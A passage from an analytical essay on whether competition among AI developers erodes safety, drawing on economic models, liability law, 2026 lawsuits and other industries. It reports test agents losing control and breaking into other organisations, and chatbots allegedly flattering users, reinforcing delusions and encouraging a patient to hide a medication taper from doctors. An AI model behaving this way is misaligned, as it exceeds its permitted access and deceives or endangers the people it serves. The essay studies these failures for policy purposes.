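The same theory gives the sceptic some support, because firms also behave better when they have spent money on things they cannot resell. A developer could rent out its chips, but it could not recover what it spent on training a model that nobody trusts.

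### How rivals can make a reputation worth more

*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002) takes a more favourable view of rivalry. After years of good service, a monopolist's customers are convinced that it is a good firm and put an occasional failure down to bad luck. The monopolist can then become less careful without losing much. Competition prevents this because disappointed customers can go elsewhere, so a firm's reputation matters only relative to its rivals'.

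In the version Hörner studies, customers leave a firm after a single bad experience. Suppose a careful firm has a 95 per cent chance of getting through a year without failing its customers, and a careless firm has a 70 per cent chance. After ten years, only 3 per cent of the careless firms are still in business, but 40 per cent of the careful ones have also closed through bad luck.

Competition does not destroy profits in this model, because customers treat a very low price as a sign that the firm will stop trying. Bar-Isaac (2004), in *Imperfect competition and commitment*, drops that assumption and finds that competition can either strengthen or weaken a firm's incentive to keep trying. A firm with some rivals loses more when it disappoints customers, but a firm with very many rivals earns so little that it has little reason to protect its reputation.

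In one example based on his formulas, a careful product scores 1 for quality and a careless one 0.85, and care costs a tenth of the highest price any buyer would pay. Rival products are close substitutes, and next period's profit counts two-thirds as much as today's. Under these assumptions, a firm with no rivals cuts quality, a firm with one to eight rivals maintains it, and a firm with nine or more also cuts it. The numbers are illustrative, so they cannot show where the AI industry stands, but the example shows that both camps could be right about different markets.

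All three models cover failures that customers experience or hear about. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company, and ChatGPT worked as before for people using it to draft letters.

### What a court can collect

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, makes people pay for harm they do to others, and victims can sue even if they never bought anything. It could therefore, in principle, make a developer pay for the part of the shared risk that the developer would otherwise ignore. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) thinks this is the great advantage of liability. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly.

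The threat of a lawsuit deters a firm too little when the firm could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer's new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, and society should want the developer to spend up to that much to remove the danger. But if the developer has only $100 billion, a court can take no more than that. Its own expected loss is then $1 billion, so it will not spend more than $1 billion on removing the danger. Economists and lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

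Anthropic and OpenAI might be unable to pay for a trillion dollars of damage, despite their trillion-dollar valuations. The value of a share depends on expected profits, and a developer that had just caused that much damage could expect little profit. If the catastrophe killed enough people, there might also be no court left to hear the case.

Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes that courts make developers pay for such disasters in advance, by adding punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that indicates a risk of one.

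In the example, the developer's calculation leaves out $9 billion of the expected harm. Suppose the same model has a 30 per cent chance of causing a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. Punitive damages of $30 billion, which the developer could afford, would then add an expected $9 billion to its costs and close the gap. If the chance were only 5 per cent, the court would have to award $180 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The scheme fails in this example once the chance falls below 9 per cent.

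A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI concedes this weakness, noting that liability struggles with uninsurable dangers that are unlikely to give a warning. Another objection is that developers might prevent the warnings without reducing the danger. A company could, for example, cut its test agents off from the internet, which would end the embarrassing break-ins during testing but leave the agents just as prone to them after release. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this is a real problem. He would have courts set higher damages where preventing the smaller harm also greatly reduces the larger one. That is sensible, but judges and juries would have to estimate how two rare events are related when one of them has never happened.

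Weil's plan also needs new law, because American courts usually require proof that a developer was negligent, and they limit punitive damages. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues for strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase, according to Harvard College (2026), where he gave a talk in February.

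Even with all of this in place, liability would leave part of the competitive problem unsolved. It can make a company pay for its own accidents, but a developer's progress may also frighten its rivals into moving faster and taking less care. According to the Institute for Law & AI post, holding the first developer responsible for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

### The lawsuits so far

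Dozens of people have sued OpenAI, and several of the cases concern deaths. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026) describes a suit filed on 27 October by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy. Wan stopped taking her medication in early 2026 and died in February. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up the schedule for stopping the medication and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model, GPT-4o, was no longer available.

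The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April, also sued in October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claims that ChatGPT reinforced his troubling ideas about life and death and that nobody warned them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that families had taken their cases to a San Francisco court, and that it was still unclear whether the company could be held legally responsible.

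Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional people, faced similar claims earlier. A Florida mother sued it in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. A settlement costs the defendant money but gives other courts no ruling on fault to follow.

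These harms are unusually easy to trace, because the conversations survive. The New York Times read Wan's and counted at least 158 times when she expressed concern about reducing her dose. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents' lawyers also argue that OpenAI's published rules for its models let users override the guidance on medical advice but not the rule against reproducing copyrighted text. If the lawyers are right, one possible reason is that OpenAI had more to fear from copyright owners than from patients. That would be evidence that the threat of a lawsuit deters carelessness, at least about the harms that well-funded plaintiffs care about.

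Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. If they are right, flattery was part of what customers liked, which makes it harder to rely on customers to demand safer products. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young people and would keep adding to them. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, after the first lawsuits, though parents' concerns or the prospect of new laws could also explain the timing.

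The number of suits overstates how many people reached this judgement independently. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight states use the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The states also had a recent success to copy, since Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

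That large sum shows how much traceable harm can cost a company, but it took a long time to arrive. Most of the states that brought cases against Meta began in 2023, and a company that discounts at 10 per cent a year would treat $18 billion due in three years as equivalent to $13.5 billion today.

### California and the agents

California's suit against OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of whether companies are liable for the kind of failure that worries safety researchers. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This matches the standard argument that competition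 makes companies careless, though a company without rivals can also be in a hurry to grow.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it found that OpenAI had misled ten million people about its safety and counted each person as a violation, each defendant would owe $25 billion. Attorney General Rob Bonta also wants the company to give up any profit it made through the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on these claims.

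Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, which may matter more for catastrophic risk. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the eight states want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such an order avoids the judgment-proof problem because it takes effect before a disaster and does not depend on what the company can pay.

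An order against OpenAI would bind only that company, however, making it more careful while giving its rivals a chance to gain ground. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's spokesman saying that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations during tests.

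The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the leading AI companies became public in September. The same month, a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. The FTC investigation is harder to read as a response to the break-in, because it also covers companies that had no part in it.

### What insurers will cover

An insurer that expects to pay for a client's accidents has a reason to inspect the client and charge it more if it is careless. In principle this makes insurers private regulators, and they could be effective because they learn from the many firms they insure.

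Some insurers have been trying to limit their cover for AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from policies they sell to businesses. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.03 per cent of the trillion-dollar harm in the example.

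Insurers prefer risks that they can measure and that affect their clients one at a time. AI has little claims history, and one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims. Insurers might therefore refuse to cover even a careful developer, so the exclusions should not be read as a judgment on developers' safety work.

The exclusions also fall mostly on the businesses that use AI, which may help the sceptics a little. A hospital whose policy does not cover a chatbot's mistakes has to pay for them itself, so it has more reason to choose a reliable chatbot or demand that the seller share the cost. But nobody is inspecting the seller on an insurer's behalf.

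### Whether customers and investors reacted

There is little sign that the market punished the companies for the incidents of 2026. In September, two months after the break-in, OpenAI was still preparing to go public at a valuation above a trillion dollars, and in October Anthropic filed to go public. The states that sued OpenAI that month claimed that ChatGPT had nearly half the American market, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

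Each of these facts has other explanations. Investors may have thought OpenAI's new safeguards had fixed the problem, or the business may have been growing fast enough to hide any loss. A single market share figure, with none from before July to compare it with, cannot show whether customers left. The figures behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth stop in June, before the worst of the news.

Customers also had few alternatives. Hörner's mechanism works only if a disappointed customer can find a firm with a better record, and in the summer of 2026 both leading developers were explaining how their agents had got into other people's computers. Klein and Leffler argue that when buyers cannot tell which firm supplied a bad product, the damage falls on the whole industry and no firm has enough reason to prevent it. Something similar may happen when buyers know which firm was responsible but conclude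 that all the firms are the same.

AI shares fell after Amodei called for slower development, which is some evidence against the view that markets punish carelessness. Other news may have contributed, but the fall is at least consistent with investors fearing a slowdown more than an accident.

### Which harms carry a price

Customers, courts and insurers punish carelessness most strongly when the harm is frequent enough for people to notice a pattern, can be traced to one company, and is small enough for that company to pay the damages. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of harm.

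| Harm | Do customers notice? | Can a victim show who caused it? | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | Often | Usually, from saved conversations | Yes |
| Agents break into another company during tests | Rarely, since they are not the victims | Yes, if the developer or the victim investigates | Yes, so far |
| Criminals use a model to make a biological weapon | Only afterwards | Perhaps not, if they used several tools | Not if it caused a pandemic |
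| An AI system escapes human control altogether | Too late to matter | Perhaps, if anyone is able to sue | No |

The sceptics are largely right about the first row. It is reasonable there to expect, as Arbel and Tokson do, that ordinary rivalry leaves companies time to test, if only to avoid liability, although the courts have yet to confirm that developers must pay. The second row depends on what happens in California. In the last two rows, a developer could go bankrupt having paid for only a small part of the harm, so neither its customers nor the courts give it enough reason to be careful.

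Care taken to avoid harming customers also helps prevent loss of control to the extent that the two harms share a cause. A developer that trains its models to follow instructions reliably, because customers complain when they don't, may also make them less likely to escape control. Adding a warning to medical answers to limit legal liability has no such effect.

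## Whether competition sets the pace of progress or only decides who leads

Much of the worry about competition is that it leaves less time to prepare for powerful AI. A sceptic can agree that this time is valuable but deny that competition shortens it. On this view, progress depends on how much computing power the industry can buy and on ideas that spread between companies within months. Competition decides which company leads, but AI reaches each level of ability at about the same time regardless of who is ahead.

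### Adding resources or dividing them

Economists study this question with models of a patent race, in which several firms seek the same invention and the first to find it takes the prize. In Loury's (1979) version, *Market Structure And Innovation*, a firm's spending determines its success rate, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. The firms' chances are independent, so their rates add up, and the average wait for the invention is one divided by the total.

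Suppose one developer has a success rate of 25 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent a month. It takes four years on average. Three such developers have a combined rate of 75 per cent, so the first success comes after 16 months on average. But the three also use three times as many chips and engineers. If they had to share what the lone developer had, the wait would depend on how a developer's success rate changes with its resources:

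| Success rate rises with | One developer | Three developers sharing the same resources |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, in proportion | 4 years | 4 years |
| The square root of resources | 4 years | 2.3 years |
| The square of resources | 4 years | 12 years |

If the success rate grows with the square root of resources, a developer with a third of the resources keeps 58 per cent of the success rate. This could happen if a lone developer funds its best idea first and gets less from each one after that, while three developers each fund a best idea of their own. If all three choose the same idea, their chances of success are no longer independent and the advantage of having three developers shrinks. If the success rate grows with the square of resources, a developer with a third of them keeps only 11 per cent, perhaps because a third of the chips cannot train a model large enough to matter.

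Loury's firms also choose how much to spend. Suppose returns follow a square root, firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and the prize is just large enough for a lone developer to choose the 25 per cent rate. His formulas then give:

| Developers | Spending by each, compared with a lone developer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 48 months |
| 2 | 120% | 22 months |
| 3 | 102% | 16 months |
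| 10 | 42% | 7 months |

Once there are two developers, each new rival makes the others spend less, because their chance of winning falls. The discovery still comes sooner because more developers are trying, though much of that speed comes from duplicated work. Loury finds that the firms together spend more than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores the loss that its success would cause the others.

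In a different model, competition does not change the amount of research. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, let each firm run as many research projects as it likes. If two firms succeed, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. An extra project therefore pays only if it succeeds and every other project fails, whoever owns the others. Suppose a project costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and the invention is worth 10 to a firm that has it alone. With three projects running, a fourth is worth 10 × 0.2 × 0.8³, or 1.02, so it goes ahead. A fifth would be worth 0.82, so it does not. The industry runs four projects whether one firm owns them all or four firms own one each.

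This is close to what the sceptic claims about AI, but the condition on prices does not seem to hold there. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and both earn billions. When a second successful project is also profitable, a new firm has a reason to start projects that existing firms would not have.

Competition can also move resources from one use to another. In Gan's model, each developer's computing power grows at the same rate however many rivals it has, so rivals can speed it up only by leading it to shift chips from customers to research. With two developers, each puts 11 per cent of its computing power into research and the takeoff lasts 28 months. With three, each puts in half and it lasts 18 months. With four, each puts in 95 per cent and it lasts about 15 months. The length of the takeoff changes proportionally much less than the share of computing power spent on research,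 because Gan assumes that quadrupling that computing power only doubles the pace.

### What a monopolist has to gain

So far, no firm in this discussion has had an old product to protect. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist with such a product gains less from inventing its replacement than a newcomer would. Suppose a monopolist earns 6 a year from its present product and would earn 10 from a new one that made the old one obsolete. It gains only 4 by inventing it. A newcomer with no existing product would gain the full 10, so it would pay much more for the same research. Gilbert (2006) calls the monopolist's weaker motive the replacement effect in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature.

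Arrow's monopolist is secure because nobody else can make the invention. Gilbert compares Arrow's result with a model he built with David Newbery, in which a newcomer might make it. Suppose the new product is better than the old one but does not make it worthless. If the newcomer gets the invention, it earns 5 and the old firm's profit drops to 2. If the monopolist gets it, the monopolist earns 10. The newcomer would pay up to 5 for the invention, while the monopolist would pay up to 8 to keep the newcomer out. A monopolist that fears a rival may therefore do more research than the rival.

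Uncertainty weakens this result. In a model by Jennifer Reinganum, research raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it, and the monopolist again invests less than the newcomer if the invention would make the old product obsolete. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that new products can also change which firm has more incentive to innovate, because a monopolist can keep selling the old version to some customers while selling the new one to others. AI companies do this when they offer a cheap model beside an expensive one.

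An AI monopolist created by merging all the developers would be secure in Arrow's sense, at least until foreign companies caught up. A company that was merely ahead would not be secure, so its lead is weak evidence of how fast it would work without rivals.

### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known attempt to settle the matter with data. It followed 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profits were as a share of sales. Plotted against competition, innovation formed an upside-down U. Companies in industries with thinner margins patented more, up to a peak where profits were about 5 per cent of sales, and patented less where margins were thinner still.

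A successful invention can reduce competition, so a correlation between competition and innovation doesn't show which causes the other. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition that came from government policy, including Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the opening of the European single market, and found that the curve had the same shape.

They explain it by the distance between rivals. Firms that are level earn little, and each can earn more by inventing something that puts it ahead. A firm that is behind already earns little, and tougher competition mainly reduces what it would gain by catching up, so it tries less. Their model also assumes that when a leader moves ahead, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology, which fits AI better than it fits most industries.

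Later tests have given mixed results. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. He suggested that British industries might have had more firms with similar levels of technology. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, cite studies supporting the curve in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the Netherlands, and others questioning it in Sweden and Japan. They conclude that the curve has "held up reasonably well" and that the relationship is, on average, more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the original paper, so she is not a neutral judge.

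In a more independent analysis, *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) refitted the British data with a method that did not force the line to turn downwards. He still found the rise and fall, with a probability above 99 per cent, but only because he kept the assumption that every industry's curve has the same shape. He also doubts that patents measure innovation well or that profit margins measure competition well.

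Natural experiments also give mixed results. Griffith and Van Reenen cite Watzinger and colleagues, who found that innovation rose substantially after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. They also cite Kang, who found that companies in illegal price-fixing cartels innovated more while the cartels were running. Kang attributes this to the extra money the cartels gave them for research.

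AI is hard to place on the curve, because a developer that spends more on its next model than it earns from the last has a negative margin. The theory's point about distance is easier to apply. Several American developers are nearly level, and the theory predicts that competition pushes such firms hardest.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google is the closest AI company to Arrow's monopolist. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They described the chatbot Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but the public could not use either. Two of the engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a release, according to The Wall Street Journal. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

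OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. In April it merged its two main AI research groups.

The replacement effect explains the delay well. Google earned more than $160 billion from search advertising in 2022, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for adverts. But Google also had reason to be careful, because, as its then head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff, a company of its standing had more to lose from wrong answers than a start-up did. His concern was reasonable. Bard made a factual error in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

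The episode is strong evidence that a rival can change when a company releases its AI, but weaker evidence that competition makes AI improve faster. Google already had the technology, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, its next major model, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. A sceptic could say that the public only found out sooner what the laboratories could already do.

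Any effect on progress itself would have to come through money and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $150 billion a year on buildings and equipment in 2022 and 2023, and more than $400 billion in 2025. Most of the increase was for AI.

Growing demand could explain the increase without any rivalry, since a monopolist with millions of new customers would also build data centres. But the executives who approved the spending gave rivalry as a reason. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than that of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence. Being late matters only if someone else gets there first, so I'd expect a secure monopolist to have built more slowly and waited to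 see how much customers would pay.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model has led for about seven weeks.

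Followers are close behind the leaders in AI. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

These figures support the sceptic in one respect, which is that no single company seems necessary to progress. If a leading model typically lasts seven weeks before another beats it, then without that model the best available score would be set back by about seven weeks. Ideas also spread between companies. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published a method for building one.

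Even if progress does not depend on any one company, competition may still affect how fast each of them works. During the year that GPT-4 led the index, the best score by definition did not rise. With no challenger, OpenAI may have felt no hurry to release something better. Gilbert describes models in which a leader eases off because it already has a large stock of knowledge, while its rivals work harder to catch up.

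Progress also sped up soon after the challengers arrived. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the earlier scores are uncertain. Competition could explain the change, but a sceptic could credit a good new idea instead, since Epoch AI links the faster pace to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Because the competition and the new methods arrived at about the same time, we cannot separate their effects from this one change of pace.

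### Whether anyone can slow down

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, thinks people could choose to slow down, which would be impossible if computing power and shared ideas fixed the pace. In a 2023 essay for TIME, she compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints, thinking that somebody else might sprint less carefully. Grace thinks the best move may be to go slowly, even for someone acting alone, because arriving first is worth nothing if the ice breaks. She says people can also talk, make commitments and check that others keep them, but have barely tried.

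In a longer essay the year before, she listed valuable technologies that people had held back, including nuclear power and human cloning. These examples are useful evidence against the idea that anything profitable will be built on schedule. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no company could have turned human cloning into a product within weeks of a rival's success.

The pauses of 2026 were too short to test whether competition sets the pace of progress. Epoch AI's index rises 15 points a year, so even Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining comes to less than 2 points, compared with a gap of about 8 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Other companies kept working, and their releases would hide a small shortfall in the best score. Any delay from Anthropic's pause would also show up only when the resulting model came out in 2027.

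A different objection to a longer pause is that chips would keep accumulating while research stopped. Researchers could use all of them at once when they started again, so progress would be faster than it would have been without the pause and would make up much of the lost ground. OpenAI made a version of this argument in February 2023, when it wrote that building AGI sooner would leave less of a "compute overhang". A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would make any overhang larger.

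In Gan's model, each developer's computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does. If a developer cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50 to 25 per cent, it finishes the takeoff in 22.1 months instead of 18. Without the growth in computing power, the same cut would have lengthened the takeoff from 18 months to about 25.5.

His formulas also imply that if all capabilities research halts for the first 12 months and then resumes at full speed with every chip that has arrived in the meantime, the takeoff ends after 23.2 months. The work itself takes 11 months instead of 18, so the year's halt delays the end by only about five months. A year's halt that begins one month before the end delays it by about 11.5 months, because so little work is left to speed up, but that remaining month of work then takes two weeks.

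A pause still has some value in the model, because safety research continues during it. Gan also counts the danger of each step forward without adding a penalty for taking the steps quickly, and someone who worries about laws and institutions keeping up would want to add one. The objection also depends on chips arriving on time while nobody is allowed to use them for research. Companies order chips because they expect to use them, so a pause that was expected to last would presumably reduce orders, except for chips meant to serve customers.

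### What would tell the two views apart

Suppose one leading developer verifiably stopped research for a year. If the best score on the index kept rising at the old rate, that would show only that the developer was replaceable, which both sides could accept. They disagree about how its rivals would respond. A sceptic expects them to carry on as before, since they have the same chips and ideas, while someone who thinks competition sets the pace expects them to ease off.

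In Gan's model, when one of three developers almost stops, its rivals cut research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. This lowers their pace by only about 16 per cent, because pace varies with the square root of the computing power spent on research. If the index moved in step, it would rise by 12.5 points in a year instead of 15, a difference about the size of one change of leader. New ideas or a delayed release could easily produce a gap that large, so test scores are a poor way to detect the slowdown.

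The share of computing power that each rival gives to research would be a much better measure. A fall from 50 to 35 per cent is large, and a company's own records would show it within weeks. Outside evaluators with access to those records could report it without revealing anything about the models. If a company's share did not change after a rival had verifiably stopped, that would be good evidence for the sceptic.

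Chip orders would test the other half of the disagreement, which is whether rivalry adds resources. If the leading developers all agreed to slow down and their orders fell, that would show competition had been increasing spending on chips. If orders held steady, the sceptic would be right that the money would have come anyway, and unused computing power would grow for as long as the slowdown lasted.

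## Other industries: when competition and safety improved together

Other industries have something close to a comparison group, which frontier AI lacks. Governments opened some markets to competition and left others closed, and economists counted the accidents and deaths in both.

### Reactors sold into competitive markets

Until the late 1990s, American nuclear plants belonged to utilities whose prices were regulated to cover their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at the market price. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

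Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, so that national trends would not distort the result. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These reactors also produced more electricity.

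Hausman thinks the explanation is that a running reactor earned far more than it cost to operate, so a shutdown was very expensive. If a reactor produced 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earned $30 above its running costs on each (both figures are invented), a month's shutdown would lose its owner about $22 million, on top of the repairs. A regulated utility had less to lose because its prices covered its costs.

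The size of the improvement is in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as data and method errors in this research and found a much smaller effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the sales had no significant effect on emergency shutdowns. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019). The replication weakens the evidence that competition made reactors safer, but does not show that it made them more dangerous.

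The sales also concentrated ownership. Before them, most companies owned only one or two reactors. Davis and Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, report that the three largest owners came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity. A company with a dozen reactors may run them better whether or not it has rivals.

### Airlines after 1978

A federal board controlled American air fares and routes until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, but safety rules stayed in place. Many people expected a price war to lead airlines to cut maintenance. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes a lawyer who wrote in 1990 that price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

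Airline accident rates kept falling after deregulation, but flying also became safer in countries that had not deregulated. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 750,000 in the following decade. Better aircraft and air traffic control presumably explain much of the improvement. Competition evidently did not stop it, but these figures cannot show that competition helped.

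Competition might still harm safety at particular airlines by reducing their profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and near-accidents, particularly if they were small. The industry's overall accident record shows no such link. More than two-thirds of the period she studied came before deregulation, so her result is better evidence about low profits than about competition.

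A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 complicates even that. Its author, Peter Madsen, works at BYU, a university in Utah, which reports that airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent an airline's results were above or below its goal. If the same is true of AI companies, the riskiest time may be when a company is close to a financial target and a small saving would help it reach that target.

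### Crash ratings

Car buyers cannot judge how well a car would protect them in a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, crashes new models into barriers and publishes ratings. In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars tested this way earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then redesigned dozens of models, many of which earned the top rating.

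Such ratings can reflect how well cars protect drivers in real crashes. For an older test, in which more of the car's front hits the barrier, the institute found that drivers of cars with the top rating were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the bottom rating.

But manufacturers improved what the institute tested. In 2016 it crash-tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well on that side. The institute began rating the passenger side the next year.

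Carmakers had a different incentive with exhaust fumes, because these mostly harm people outside the car. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran. The researchers it covers measured competition by each company's market share and the number of similar cars available to buyers, and their models linked fiercer competition to more cheating. So carmakers responded to competition by protecting their customers better in crashes and, in at least some cases, by cheating on emissions tests that protected everyone else.

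### Two reforms of English hospitals

England has introduced competition between its public hospitals twice, with different results. In 2006 the government began paying hospitals a fixed price for each treatment and required that patients be offered a choice of five hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used records from 162 hospitals to compare those that had rivals nearby with more isolated ones, before and after the change. It found that where hospitals had more rivals nearby, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

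In the earlier reform, which began in 1991, local health authorities bargained with hospitals over price as well as the number of patients. In *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, Propper, Burgess and Green (2004) averaged each hospital's death rate after heart attacks over three years in the late 1990s. They found slightly higher death rates where hospitals faced more competition, after allowing for differences between patients.

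That study compared hospitals at one point in time, so some other difference between them could explain the result. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999, while the government first promoted competition and later discouraged it. In the version published in 2008, hospitals with more rivals cut their waiting times but had more heart-attack deaths. Health authorities could see the waiting times, but nobody outside the system could see individual hospitals' death rates until the government published them in 1999.

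An invented example shows why the way hospitals are paid might matter. Suppose a treatment costs a hospital £2,000 per patient and better nursing would add £100. If the price is fixed at £3,000, better nursing cuts the hospital's margin from £1,000 to £900, which is worthwhile if it attracts at least 12 per cent more patients. If hospitals instead bargain over price with an authority that cannot see the quality of nursing, the authority will choose on price. A hospital that matches a rival's offer of £2,100 then earns £100 per patient without better nursing and nothing with it.

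Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, because an ambulance usually takes them to a nearby one. Competition for other patients can therefore affect heart-attack care only indirectly, for example by improving how the whole hospital is run or by drawing staff away from emergencies. Competition for AI customers would likewise reduce catastrophic risk only as a side effect.

### Garages that sell a pass

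Many American states license private garages to check whether cars pollute too much. Drivers usually want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say in which garage a driver uses. New York fixed the price of the test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price.

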